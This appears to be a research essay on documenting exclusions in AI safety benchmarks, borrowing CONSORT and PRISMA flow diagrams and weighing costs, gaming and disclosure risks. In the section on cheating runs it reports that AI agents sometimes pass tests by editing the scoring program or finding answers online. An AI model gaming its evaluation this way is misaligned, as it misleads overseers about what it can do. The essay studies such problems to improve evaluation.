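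The 172 instructions removed earlier for their status included some whose tasks had failed or timed out in normal use. Johnson and Lee had planned this exclusion in advance because such records might be incomplete, but it means the trial provides little evidence about the instructions that cause businesses the most trouble.

#### Refusals and non-answers

Refusals can change a result even when evaluators keep them in the count. Lin and colleagues scored an answer as truthful if it avoided saying anything false, so "no comment" counted as truthful, and a model that gave this reply to every question would score 100%. They recognised the problem and also recorded how many answers were informative, so readers can see how excluding uninformative answers would change the scores.

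| Model and prompt | True, all answers | Informative | True, informative answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, standard prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 19% |
| Largest GPT-3, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 34% |
| Smallest UnifiedQA | 58.0% | 49.2% | 16% |

The last column is the share of answers that were both true and informative divided by the share that were informative. Among informative answers, the prompt encouraging truthfulness raises GPT-3's rate of true answers from 19% to 34%. When all answers count, the rate almost triples, but much of that increase comes from vaguer answers. Among informative answers, GPT-3 with this prompt is also about twice as truthful as the smallest UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, though the two score about the same when all answers count.

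Declining to answer is often better than stating a falsehood, so a safety test should give some credit for it. But if a model declines the questions it would have got wrong, excluding its non-answers makes it look more knowledgeable than it is. Lin and colleagues published the number of non-answers beside the score, so readers can calculate the score with or without them.

#### Runs in which the model cheated

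Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by editing the program that scores them or finding the answer online. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It solves the task in 40, fails without cheating in 40, and passes by cheating in 20. Its score is 60% if the evaluators count the cheating as success, 40% if they count it as failure, and 50% if they drop those attempts.

Dropping the tasks on which the model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have succeeded on them as often as on the rest. But models may well cheat more on tasks they cannot do. If the model would have failed all 20, its correct score is 40%, and dropping them overstates its ability just as leaving out failed attempts would.

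METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, normally counts a run as a failure if it finds that the model cheated. This keeps the denominator fixed and gives the model no credit for work it did not do. But some models could have completed the task honestly, so when the purpose is to detect a dangerous capability, counting these runs as failures could make a model look safer than it is.

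The July 2026 guide from the international network of government AI institutes offers little help with this because it does not cover agent tests, where models have the most opportunity to cheat.

Deciding what counts as cheating can also be difficult. GPT-5.2 did not break any rule when it used its memory of release notes to solve a SWE-bench task, and a human programmer who remembered the same notes would seem well informed. But the benchmark was supposed to measure whether a model could solve unfamiliar problems, and this success is weak evidence that it could. Evaluators could report quite different scores from identical transcripts depending on whether they accept such runs, and readers would need the number of disputed runs to reconcile the scores.

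## A flow record for safety datasets: what carries over and what must change

Johnson and Lee could use the CONSORT diagram unchanged because their experiment was a randomised trial, but few safety benchmarks are. Benchmark builders gather a pool of items, discard many and give the rest to every model, so no step matches the random assignment of patients to groups. Builders can still borrow a good deal from medicine. The literature review is often the closer model for constructing a dataset, and CONSORT becomes more useful once testing begins.

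### What carries over from clinical trials

As in a trial report, the flow record for a safety dataset should give counts at each stage and specific reasons for exclusions. "Low quality" is as vague as "protocol deviation" is in a trial report, so builders should state what was wrong with the items.

Trialists also write down their rules in advance so that they cannot adjust them to suit the results. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rule can matter. Its benchmark tests whether AI judges notice when a clinical note omits something from the consultation. Each item is a pair of notes, one complete and one with a single fact removed, added or altered. An automatic check limited how much the text of the two notes could differ. The first limits rejected 210 of 411 pairs, and looser ones rejected 97. The researchers allowed themselves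 one revision of the limits, made it before checking the meaning of the edits, and published both numbers.

Randomisation does not carry over to safety datasets, and its nearest equivalent is the moment when someone first sees how models perform. After that, builders could remove items that a favoured model fails, even unintentionally. For each removal, the record should therefore state which models' results the builders had already seen. For difficulty filtering, this means naming the reference models.

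### Why literature reviews are a closer model

In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question and apply stated criteria to decide which to include. PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a widely used guideline for reporting these reviews. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version, which has a 27-item checklist and a flow diagram.

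Literature reviewers and dataset builders both collect a large pool from several sources, remove duplicates, screen the rest quickly and examine what is left more closely. Some AI safety researchers already use PRISMA to report how they selected papers for a review. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found 2,734 records for *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of research on AI evaluation and safety. They removed 527 duplicates and screened the other 2,207, then assessed 389 studies in detail, excluding 16 and including 373. A benchmark paper could report the same counts for its prompts.

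Several parts of PRISMA suit datasets better than anything in CONSORT. A companion guide, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, recommends separate counts for records excluded by people and by software. This matters for datasets because a language model may reject thousands of prompts that nobody reads. The problem is milder in literature reviews. The EQUATOR Network's *8. Selection Process* describes a Cochrane service that removes records already known not to be randomised trials, without anyone checking them again.

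The PRISMA diagram also has a box for updated reviews, which gives the number of studies in the previous version. Benchmarks often build on earlier versions too. Of the 500 pairs that Fox and colleagues released, 315 came from an earlier version. Since builders usually discover problems only by looking at their data, they will need to change some of their rules. PRISMA allows this as long as reviewers describe and explain any changes to their original plan.

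Reviewers also list the studies they excluded that might seem to qualify, with an explanation for each. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* does something similar for whole datasets, naming several that it rejected, including School of Reward Hacks and OS-Harm, and two that it admitted and later withdrew. BBEH Mini was too unrealistic and too slow to annotate, and SafeAgentBench-Abstracted overlapped with another dataset. The researchers disclosed the withdrawals because they consider removing datasets afterwards "exactly the manoeuvre that makes complementarity results unreproducible".

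That is a good but incomplete precedent. The paper gives the number of benchmarks screened only as "more than forty" and provides no numerical breakdown of the rejections. The team withdrew BBEH Mini after annotation had begun, so readers would also want to know whether anyone had looked at the results before then.

PRISMA needs some changes before it fits datasets. Reviewers treat two records as duplicates only if they refer to the same report. Dataset builders often remove near-copies as well, so their count of duplicates means little without the similarity threshold they used.

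PRISMA's flow diagram also gives reasons only for studies that reviewers exclude after retrieving the full report. In Ulurmak and Kurban's survey, 16 of the 1,834 exclusions after deduplication happened at that stage. The other 1,818 happened during quick screening, where PRISMA requires only a count. Datasets also lose most of their items in quick screening, so builders should give reasons at every stage.

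### Where CONSORT is the better guide

A literature review has no stage equivalent to running a model on a benchmark. CONSORT's layout is more useful for that stage because it gives each group in a trial its own column, and a flow record can do the same for each model.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* shows why a single total of excluded answers is not enough. The researchers compared people who answered questions alone with people who had help from an AI model. On one dataset, participants had to mark four statements as true or false, and the scoring program accepted only one answer format. It silently dropped 25.8% of the answers from people working alone, but only 0.08% from people using one form of AI help, because that interface controlled how they typed their answers. This difference explained most of the apparent benefit of that form of help.

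The researchers found the problem and relaxed the scoring rule, which recovered 1,376 of 11,043 answers. If they had reported only that the program rejected about one answer in eight, readers could not have seen that nearly all the rejected answers came from one side. The same imbalance could arise between two AI models if one formats its answers less predictably.

Extra data can also distort a comparison. In the same study, answers collected before the researchers built their testing platform had no label, so the software counted them as from people working alone. On one dataset, this gave the unassisted group about seven answers per question, against about three for the assisted groups. The researchers used each group's most common answer as its verdict, and larger groups tend to be more accurate, so working alone looked better than it was. They were right to remove the old answers, and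 a flow record should include the removal because it changed the direction of the result.

### Tracking what kind of items go

Neither PRISMA's diagram nor CONSORT's has a place to record composition shift. In 2023, a group of medical AI researchers proposed adding a diagram to Data Cards, Google's documentation format, so that readers of medical AI studies could see how each exclusion changed the mix of patients as well as the number. In their example, which used intensive-care records, requiring a particular blood test cut the share of Black patients from 9.1% to 6.1%.

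Members of the group have since written free software to draw these diagrams. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the software with a hypothetical study of whether signs of heart damage predict death in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study starts with everyone in a large American intensive-care database.

| Patients remaining | Number | White | Average age |
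|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the database | 126,750 | 77.6% | 62.8 |
| No known heart disease | 117,489 | 78.0% | 62.5 |
| Sepsis | 17,161 | 78.0% | 64.6 |
| Had a troponin test for heart damage | 1,094 | 85.3% | 69.1 |

The last step removes patients without a test result, because the study needs one for every patient. Doctors do not order the test at random, and the patients who had one were older, sicker and more often white.

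Equiflow measures each change as a standardised mean difference, which is the change divided by the typical spread of the data. When the share of a group goes from p₁ to p₂, the size of the difference is:

|p₁ − p₂| / √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / 2)

This gives 0.073 divided by 0.385, or 0.19, for the rise in the share of white patients from 78.0% to 85.3%. Ellen and colleagues suggest that a value above 0.1 may indicate a meaningful change, though they advise researchers to judge this by their research question.

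A single summary figure can make large differences in small groups easy to miss. Across all ethnic groups, the software gives a difference of 0.2 for the last step, which statisticians conventionally call small. Yet 7.0% of white patients remained (933 of 13,387), compared with 1.7% of Hispanic patients (11 of 666). Similarly, if a filter removed half the prompts in a language that made up 2% of a pool, the difference would be only 0.08, below the suggested threshold. Builders should therefore publish the counts for each group beside the summary figure.

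The number of records removed is also a poor guide to how much a dataset's composition changes. In a second example, Ellen and colleagues kept only each patient's first stay in intensive care, which cut the records by almost a third, from 94,458 to 65,366. None of the differences they measured at that step exceeded 0.07.

Safety researchers could use the same software on a table of prompts with columns for topic, language and source. They would still need to check the output. Ellen and colleagues' table lists 55,564 women and 66,655 men at the second step of the sepsis study. These add up to 122,219, which is more than the 117,489 in the group.

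### Cases that do not fit a simple diagram

Equiflow checks that each exclusion makes the dataset smaller. Patients in a database stay as they are, but prompts can return after removal, change their wording or appear in any quantity the builders choose. Fox and colleagues ran into most of these complications and documented them unusually well. They published this account of the earlier version of their benchmark:

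| Stage or reason | Pairs of notes |
|---|---|
| Built | 411 |
| Removed: omission still faulty after three rewrites and an automatic deletion | 27 |
| Removed: added or altered fact still faulty after three rewrites | 25 |
| Removed: failed the check, and the team had ruled out rewriting | 17 |
| Removed: based on a note that the team had excluded | 9 |
| Kept | 333 |

The numbers add up, and the reasons for exclusion are specific. The nine pairs based on excluded notes are easy to overlook because the pairs themselves may have had nothing wrong with them. Prompts are lost in the same way when a benchmark drops the scenario they were written for.

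#### Repeated passes

Builders often run a filter, dislike the result, fix something and run it again. Fox and colleagues had a language model list the facts in each consultation, and discarded any list with serious errors that one revision could not fix. On 57 recorded consultations, they discarded 19 lists (33.3%) in the first run. Better instructions for the model reduced that to 13, removing a misleading header from the transcripts reduced it to 11, and a final change reduced it to four (7.0%).

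The researchers had decided beforehand to report the final rate whatever it was, and to rewrite the instructions only once. But the last improvement came partly from deleting nine disputed entries from seven lists instead of discarding the whole lists. A reader who saw only "4 of 57" would not know about the deleted entries.

The simplest solution is to draw the diagram for the final pass and add a line for each earlier pass, giving the number of items removed and what changed afterwards. Each item also needs a permanent identifier, because removed items can come back. Fox and colleagues' final benchmark includes 34 pairs that had failed as complete omissions because traces of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note. The team sensibly relabelled them as partial omissions. Without identifiers, someone adding up the two versions could count the same pair as both removed and new.

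#### Edited items

A diagram of removals doesn't show repairs, because repairing an item leaves the count unchanged. Fox and colleagues began with 98 doctors' notes from public collections and edited every one, making between 15 and 19 changes per note on average. Seventeen notes still failed the strictest check, and the researchers kept them and recorded which they were. The diagram would show only that 98 notes entered this step and 98 left it.

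Edits can change a score as much as removals can. Rewording a harmful request to make it clearer may also make it easier for models to refuse. Builders should therefore count edited items separately in the flow record and keep the original wording so that others can test both versions.

#### Items that fail several checks

When building their newer pairs, Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and rejected 55. The rejected pairs failed 90 checks in total. The fact was still present somewhere in 29 pairs, the note no longer read naturally in 28, other information was lost in 18, and text that did not state the fact was lost in 15. Because some pairs failed more than one check, subtracting all 90 failures from 126 would leave 36 pairs instead of the actual 71.

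Builders who apply filters one after another avoid this double counting, but the count for each filter then depends on the order. Suppose 300 of 1,000 prompts are too short, 200 are not in English, and 100 are both. If the length filter runs first, it removes 300 prompts and the language filter removes 100. In the opposite order, each removes 200. The pool loses 400 prompts either way, but the language filter looks twice as important when it runs first.

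Under PRISMA, each exclusion is given a primary reason, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Builders can do the same in the diagram and use a separate table to report items that failed more than one filter. If they stop checking an item after its first failure, they won't have this information and should state the order of the filters instead.

#### Generated candidates

The hardest case is a pool that a language model wrote. Unlike the number of patients who come to a clinic, the number of drafts a model writes depends mostly on when somebody stops it. *AIR-BENCH Live* keeps five of every eight drafts by design, so its 62.5% retention rate doesn't measure their quality. A team that generated 100,000 prompts to find 1,000 good ones may have had a bad generator, strict standards or a large budget.

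For generated items, it is useful to report the model and instructions that produced them, the number of drafts, and the rule for stopping. Builders should also count these drafts separately from prompts they collected from people. Otherwise, easily generated extra drafts could make a benchmark look more selective than it is.

### A minimal and a full record

A minimal record could fit in one table in a paper. The full version would also need a data file with a row for every candidate item.

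| Field | Minimal record | The full record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Number of items from each source; for generated items, the model and the stopping rule | Search terms, generation instructions and known exclusions in the source datasets |
| Each removal step, in order | Number entering, removed and leaving; the exact rule; whether a person or a model applied it | Every check that each item failed |
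| Timing | Whether the builders chose the rule before seeing any model's results, and which models they had tested | A dated plan, with an explanation of each change |
| Edits | Number of items changed and kept | The original and final wording |
| Repeated passes | Number of passes | Counts for each pass; items that returned |
| Composition | Share of each main topic and language in the pool and the final set | The same counts after every step |
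| Final set | Numbers released, withheld and set aside for other uses | Links to earlier and later versions |
| Test run, for each model | Number of items attempted, scored and lost, with reasons; how the score treats each loss | The result for every item |
| Removed items | Whether the builders kept copies | Model scores on a random sample; a list of borderline exclusions |

Readers can work out worst-case bounds from the minimal record alone. To estimate the actual error, they need the full record's scores on a sample of the removed items.

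The row for each item is useful even to readers who accept all the exclusions. Fox and colleagues label every pair with its origin because they built some of the omissions with an older method. Without these labels, nobody could check whether the older pairs changed the result. The best of their eight judge designs scored 0.634 on all the omissions, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.610 on the 185 newer pairs alone. The older pairs were slightly easier, but they hardly affected the conclusion that the judges were poor at noticing omissions.

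Builders should fill in the record as they work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* accounts for 416 of the 422 people who contributed answers, but complete counts of recruits, withdrawals and rejections are unavailable. The surviving records also don't show whether the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the paper treats differences between conditions as observational.

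### A worked example

Suppose a team builds a benchmark of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate prompts | – | 12,000 |
| Duplicates and near-copies | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Low quality: garbled, incomplete or off-topic | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Disputed: reviewers disagreed about whether the request was harmful | 1,700 | 5,500 |
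| Too easy: every reference model refused | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Withheld from release as hazardous | 100 | 1,400 |

The team then tests a new model on the 1,500 prompts left after difficulty filtering, including the 100 that the team will not release. The model complies with 300 of the 1,500, or 20%. The team also runs the 4,000 easy prompts, and the model refuses them all. The model therefore complies with 300 of the 5,500 valid prompts, or 5.5%.

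| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 of 1,500 | How often does the model comply with requests that at least one reference model did not refuse? |
| 5.5% | 300 of 5,500 | How often does it comply with all the distinct, clearly harmful requests in the pool? |
| 14.3% to 21.4% | 200 to 300 of 1,400 | What could an outsider find by testing it on the public prompts? |

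The 20% is better for comparing strong models, since prompts that every model refuses don't help distinguish them. But it would be a misleading estimate of how often the model complies with harmful requests in general. The range for the public prompts is wide because the model might have complied with all of the withheld prompts or with none. The team could remove this uncertainty by publishing the model's score on those 100 prompts without revealing their text.

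The easy prompts are still worth testing. Suppose a second model also complies with 20% of the 1,500, but with 5% of the 4,000 easy prompts as well. The two models tie on the published benchmark, yet the second complies with 500 of the 5,500 valid prompts, or 9.1%. Its additional failures are more worrying because every reference model recognised those requests as harmful.

A team doesn't need to run all 4,000 prompts on every new model. If a model refuses every prompt in a random sample of 300 easy ones, its true compliance rate on such prompts is probably below 1%. In the example, that would put the first model's overall compliance rate between 5.5% and about 6.2%.

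The 5.5% depends on how the team assembled the pool. If the team had generated another 5,500 valid prompts that every model refused, the same 300 failures would be 2.7% of the total, and the 20% would not change. If most of the pool is generated, the lower figure therefore depends partly on when the team stopped generating prompts, and the stopping rule should appear beside it.

The disputed prompts belong in neither the 20% rate nor the 5.5% rate, because reviewers could not agree on whether a model should refuse them. But they make up almost a quarter of the 7,200 prompts that passed the quality check, and models may differ most on requests of this kind.

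None of these figures estimates how often the model would comply with harmful requests in everyday use. For that, the team would need a representative sample of what people ask, with near-duplicates kept. Removing near-duplicates makes sense for a test of how many kinds of request a model can handle. But if 500 people sent nearly the same request, an estimate of everyday risk should count it 500 times, because the copies show how common it is.

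## Costs, risks and who would require it

Builders have to spend time on a flow record, while readers get most of the benefit. Exclusion counts let readers calculate worst-case bounds, and exact exclusion rules let another team repeat the pipeline. Together they make a questionable filter easier to spot.

A basic record of exclusions can be short. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI research assistants can find papers and organise them as experts would, reports five counts. It started with more than 200 survey articles. Requiring a diagram that classifies the field left about 140, dropping articles with few citations left about 110, checking the scope left about 90, and expert review left 72. The citation filter is worth checking because models have probably seen more discussion of well-known surveys in training and may do worse on obscure ones. Readers who saw only the final 72 would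 not know to check it. But the starting count is given only as "200+", with no upper limit, so readers can't calculate bounds for all the candidates.

Software can count excluded items exactly with almost no extra work. Most filters are programs that take a list of items and return a shorter one, so a few more lines of code can count both lists and save the counts with the rule, its settings and the date. Human review needs a little more, such as a menu of reasons for reviewers to choose from when they reject an item.

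### What a record would cost

No study appears to have measured how long a flow record takes. The closest evidence comes from Heger and colleagues (2022), who asked 14 staff at a large technology company to answer the 51 questions in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Most who finished took between 30 minutes and three hours. One person took five to six hours, but spent only one or two of them on the questions.

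Those times are probably too short for good documentation. Heger and colleagues analysed 11 sets of answers, and only the slowest person's were consistently detailed. When the others didn't know something, they often left the answer blank or wrote that they were unsure.

The estimate below is illustrative and assumes a benchmark like the invented one in the previous section, with 12,000 candidates, five removal steps and 1,800 prompts that human reviewers rejected as low quality.

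| Task | Hours if logged during construction | Hours if reconstructed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adding identifiers and logging code, or finding the old files and scripts | 3 | 8 |
| Writing down each rule (30 minutes), or rerunning each step (2 hours) | 2.5 | 10 |
| Choosing a reason for 1,800 rejections (5 seconds each), or rereading a sample of 300 (1 minute each) | 2.5 | 5 |
| Counting the answers lost in test runs | 1 | 3 |
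| Checking the totals and writing the table | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 30 |

At $100 an hour, the record would cost $1,000 if made during construction or $3,000 if made afterwards, though either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even $3,000 is small for a large project. OpenAI had three developers review each of 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and if each review took ten minutes, the reviews alone took about 850 hours. For a 100-hour student project, the ten hours needed to make the record during construction would be a tenth of the total, though a project that size would usually have fewer steps to record.

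The gap between the two columns is more certain than the totals. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners, who commonly called documentation "tedious". One had to write new code to answer each question about a dataset. Others had to track down colleagues who had changed teams or left. Many found it easier to keep rough notes as they worked and tidy them up later. Some losses are permanent. For example, the model used to filter TruthfulQA is no longer available.

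The full record costs more because builders also have to run models on removed items. Testing ten models on a sample of 300 removed prompts means 3,000 answers, or $30 at one cent each. If the items are agent tasks that cost $5 per attempt, the same test costs $15,000. Sampling only 30 tasks would cut that to $1,500, but a model that failed none of them could still have a true failure rate as high as about 10%, compared with about 1% if it failed none of 300.

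### Forms that nobody fills in

The most practical objection to any new documentation is that few teams will complete it. The burden of completing earlier templates held them back, and Reuel and colleagues point out that manual forms also duplicate work teams have already done for other documents. Their own schema has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks they examined. One person Heger and colleagues interviewed said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

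Automation addresses much of this objection, and practitioners in both interview studies wanted it. Several practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study already considered their scripts the best documentation of a dataset. A flow record fits that view because the script that removes items can also count them.

But the parts that software can't fill in may be the most informative. A program can record that a filter removed 4,000 prompts on a certain date, but not why the team wanted the filter or whether someone had already seen a favoured model fail those prompts. Heger and colleagues warn that full automation would also conflict with one purpose of documentation, which is to make people think about their data. It makes sense for software to fill in the counts and for builders to write a sentence or two about each rule.

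It is also unclear how far the interviews apply to public benchmarks. All but two of Heger and colleagues' participants chose datasets for use inside the company. The two preparing a dataset for release saw more value in questions about maintaining it, which the others mostly considered irrelevant. Builders who want outsiders to use their benchmark may likewise be more willing to document it.

### Revealing dangerous or secret material

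A team that withholds its most hazardous prompts has, in effect, made a list of the best prompts for an attacker to try. Describing the withheld prompts in too much detail could reveal some of them.

ISED, the Canadian government department that includes the country's AI Safety Institute, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* in 2026. It treats openness as the default but accepts that some test material is too dangerous to publish. For such material, it advises evaluators to withhold the contents but share how they created and validated the dataset, with enough metadata, and possibly some synthetic examples, for others to assess the results. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developers who need to fix any problems.

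Most of a flow record is metadata of this kind. Reporting that a team withheld 100 of 1,500 prompts as hazardous gives an attacker almost no useful information. But there are exceptions, and ISED warns evaluators to consider what readers could infer from published details.

Suppose a team publicly records that it withheld two prompts about a named toxin because a particular model gave correct instructions for making it. An attacker then knows which toxin to ask about and which model to ask. The public version could instead give one count for all withheld chemical prompts and the reason "hazardous", while a trusted body receives the full explanation.

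Readers can sometimes recover a hidden small number by subtraction. If a record shows 40 withheld prompts across three topics, with 25 on one and 12 on another, the third must have three. The builders would have to merge that topic with another to hide its count. Readers would lose little, because worst-case bounds for the whole benchmark depend only on the total. Updates can also leak information. If the number of withheld prompts on a topic falls by one just as a new prompt on that topic appears in the public set, readers can guess that the new prompt was previously withheld.

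Publishing exact exclusion rules is sometimes a risk too. If a company uses the same classifier to filter a dataset and to block dangerous requests from its users, publishing the threshold could help people write requests that fall just below it. The company could publish the number of items removed and the classifier's error rate but keep the threshold private.

Secrecy also protects benchmarks from contamination, which happens when models train on the test questions. ISED advises evaluators to hold back part of each benchmark, and suggests that only withholding a large proportion would substantially reduce the risk. Releasing removed duplicates can undermine this protection, because a near-copy of a secret question is almost as useful for cheating as the question itself. Builders who release their removed items should first take out anything that closely matches the private set, but they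 can still publish the counts of removed items.

### Gaming the numbers

Once people judge benchmarks by their flow records, builders may adjust the records to look good. They could pad the initial pool with careless drafts to seem rigorous, or start counting after the first filter to seem to have made few choices. They could also relabel awkward exclusions, for instance by recording refused prompts as technical errors.

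Padding the pool is partly self-defeating because it widens the worst-case bounds on any rate over the pool. If a team keeps 1,500 of 100,000 candidates, the bounds are 98.5 percentage points apart, and readers should be able to see from the rule for stopping generation why they are so wide. Starting the count late is harder to detect because the record looks cleaner and the bounds are narrower.

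Relabelling is easier to catch if someone can inspect the items. Every item marked as a duplicate should closely match an item the team kept, and a program can check this in minutes. Builders could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the candidate file before they test any models. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor could later confirm that the team had not edited the file after seeing the results. The fingerprint would not prove that the file included every candidate.

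A reporting requirement would not stop a builder determined to lie. *PsychDisclosure.org* (LeBel, Borsboom and colleagues, 2013) argued that lying would be rare under a similar rule in psychology, because people find it much harder to make a false statement than to leave something out. That is plausible, but it applies better to invented numbers than to favorable labels for exclusions, since a builder who calls a disputed prompt "low quality" may not feel dishonest.

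### A tidy diagram on a poor benchmark

A flow record could also make a weak benchmark look better than it is, because a diagram whose numbers all add up looks careful even if the questions are unrealistic or the answers wrong. Humanity's Last Exam reported better counts than most benchmarks, but experts still disputed more than a seventh of its answers.

CONSORT diagrams have the same limitation. The best protection is not to turn the record into a badge or a score. Reuel and colleagues show which information is missing from a benchmark's documentation without grading it or setting a pass mark. Some readers will still mistake a neat record for a sign of quality. But because of the exclusion paradox, benchmarks and datasets that don't report their exclusions can also get credit they don't deserve.

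### Rules that slow exploratory work

Builders often learn what makes a good test item by collecting bad ones, and they may change a filter a dozen times in a week. If each change needed a form and a justification, some would stop improving the filter. Others might avoid looking closely at their data because they would have to report whatever they removed. ISED similarly warns that overly rigid approaches to evaluation reports in general could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

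However, builders can keep a flow record without fixing any rule in advance. They can experiment freely and record each earlier pass in a single line. The stricter requirements need to start only when someone first sees how the models under test perform.

LeBel and colleagues also argue that disclosure is fairer to exploratory researchers than the current system. People who openly describe their false starts now compete with people who present a polished result as if they had planned it. Disclosure is fairer only if reviewers don't penalize it. A reviewer who sees that a team discarded 60% of its prompts may trust the benchmark less than one whose builders don't report what they discarded, so reviewers would need guidance too.

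### Cheaper alternatives

#### One sentence

The alternative that takes the least work comes from psychology. In *A 21 Word Solution*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2012) proposed that researchers include one sentence in their papers confirming that they report all data exclusions, experimental manipulations and measures, and how they decided on the sample size.

Some journals soon took up the idea. According to the researchers' blog post *Reviewers are asking for it* (2013), *Management Science* adopted a policy close to their recommendations that year, and *Psychological Science* was to begin requiring similar disclosures in January 2014. The idea also met resistance. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) wrote that they had been ready to be ignored but "not ready to be opposed". In a survey of more than 1,200 psychologists that LeBel and colleagues cite, only 52% agreed that disclosing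 excluded observations should be a condition of publication.

LeBel and colleagues tested voluntary disclosure by emailing authors about 347 recent articles in four leading psychology journals. They told the authors that the email's four questions would take at most five minutes to answer. One question was whether the article reported the number of excluded observations and the criterion for excluding them. LeBel, Paunonen and colleagues (2013) reproduce the email on a conference poster.

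By March 2013, 161 authors had replied, and 88.8% of them said that their article had fully reported its exclusions. About 18 articles therefore had exclusions that readers could not have fully known about. These answers are self-reported, and authors with something to hide were probably less likely to reply. Counting the 186 who did not reply, the rate would be between 41%, if none of them had fully reported their exclusions, and 95%, if all of them had.

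A version for datasets might read: "We report the size of the candidate pool, every removal with its reason, and every answer left out of the scores." It would take a minute to add, and authors who included it but left out a removal would be making a false statement. But authors can sign it without much thought, as some probably did with the checklists at language-processing conferences. The sentence also provides no numbers. A psychologist who excluded four participants can give the details in one line, but a dataset builder who removed 10,000 prompts in five steps still needs a table.

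#### Releasing the removed items

If a team published everything it removed, readers could run models on the removed items and measure the effect of each filter directly. This would take the team little extra work if its files were in order. But the team can't release hazardous prompts, private conversations or near-copies of secret questions, and those may be the removals that matter most. Readers would also need labels giving the reason for each removal, and a release with those labels would already contain most of a flow record.

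#### Preregistration

Preregistration can be unusually convincing in AI research, because researchers can file their plan before the model they will test exists.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this in a study of p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first tested 14 existing models with 11 configurations each. On March 25, 2026, they registered their datasets, the configurations, rules for reading and excluding answers, and criteria for choosing future models. They then applied the plan to the six eligible models released afterwards. Nobody could have chosen the exclusion rules to suit those models' results, which did not yet exist.

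Preregistration is an excellent way to deal with run-time exclusions, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a standard protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. It is less suited to building a dataset, where many problems appear only after the team starts reading the items. Researchers also still need to report a count of what they removed, because a plan describes only what they intend to remove.

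#### Confidential disclosure

A team could show its full record to an auditor, who would publish only a confirmation that the totals are correct and the reasons for exclusion are sound. This would suit the most hazardous benchmarks and matches ISED's category of trusted bodies. But readers would have to rely on the auditor's judgement, and auditing the 195 safety benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue at one a day would take one person most of a working year.

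The sentence and preregistration work best as additions to a short public table of counts. Hiring an auditor is worth the expense mainly when the builders can't show the public what they removed.

### Who could require a record

#### Conferences

Conferences are the easiest place to start because researchers want to publish there and some conferences already require dataset documentation. In May 2026 the chairs of the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets announced that authors must include responsible-AI information in the Croissant file that the track already required for each dataset (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*).

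The required information includes cleaning and filtering steps. Under NeurIPS's 2026 hosting guidelines, authors should describe these steps so that others can reproduce the pipeline. Reviewers check for this information, and omitting it may be grounds for rejection. An online validator also tests whether the file is complete and correctly formatted. NeurIPS would only need to add to the existing field the number of items entering and leaving each step, which the validator could check by subtraction.

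The rule has gaps. Many tests of AI agents are software environments, and authors who submit an environment instead of a fixed dataset don't have to follow the hosting guidelines. The track's 2026 call for papers does require them to submit their code, but working code doesn't show which tasks they discarded. The rule also suits mostly secret benchmarks poorly. NeurIPS's 2026 FAQ allows a private test set if the authors mention and describe it, but the public part must be the main contribution. A conference also has no power over benchmarks that companies publish only on their own websites.

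Individual reviewers can ask for disclosure before any rule requires it. In 2013 Simmons and colleagues helped write a standard disclosure request that reviewers could paste into every report. Because the wording was always the same, authors had less reason to take the request personally and could not use it to identify the reviewer. A similar request for candidate counts would take reviewers almost no effort.

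#### Dataset hosts

Sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle host many datasets that never appear at a conference. They generate the basic part of a Croissant metadata file automatically, but builders must add the responsible-AI fields themselves. The sites could show an "items removed" field on every dataset's page, even when it is empty, which might embarrass some builders into filling it in.

Dataset hosts have less reason to refuse an upload, since they compete for users. They could automatically count the items that builders add or delete between published versions. But hosts see a dataset only after the builders have filtered it, so the builders would have to report the items they excluded earlier, which are usually more numerous.

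#### Laboratories

A conference can require benchmark builders to account for their prompts, but when an AI company runs a benchmark on its own models, only the company knows how many answers its safety filter blocked or its scoring program failed to read. McCaslin and colleagues offer companies a three-page reporting template for STREAM. One more line in it could give the numbers of items the company attempted, scored and dropped.

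Companies can also influence benchmark builders through their choice of benchmarks. Builders like to see their work in the report on a major new model, so they would have a strong incentive to publish flow records if a company used only benchmarks that had them. But a company has little reason to publicise exclusions that make its own model look better. Voluntary adoption would probably work best for benchmark construction, where the company's interests are less directly at stake.

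#### Government institutes

Government institutes can publish guidance and receive material too dangerous to publish, but most can't force anyone to follow their advice. The draft guidance on running benchmarks from NIST, a US agency, is meant to encourage "voluntary adoption" of good practices, for example.

Governments have more leverage as buyers. According to NIST, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an agreement to support AI evaluation during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. A government buyer could require a company to report run-time exclusions before considering its test results. This would reach companies that never submit papers to conferences, but only if they want to sell to the government.

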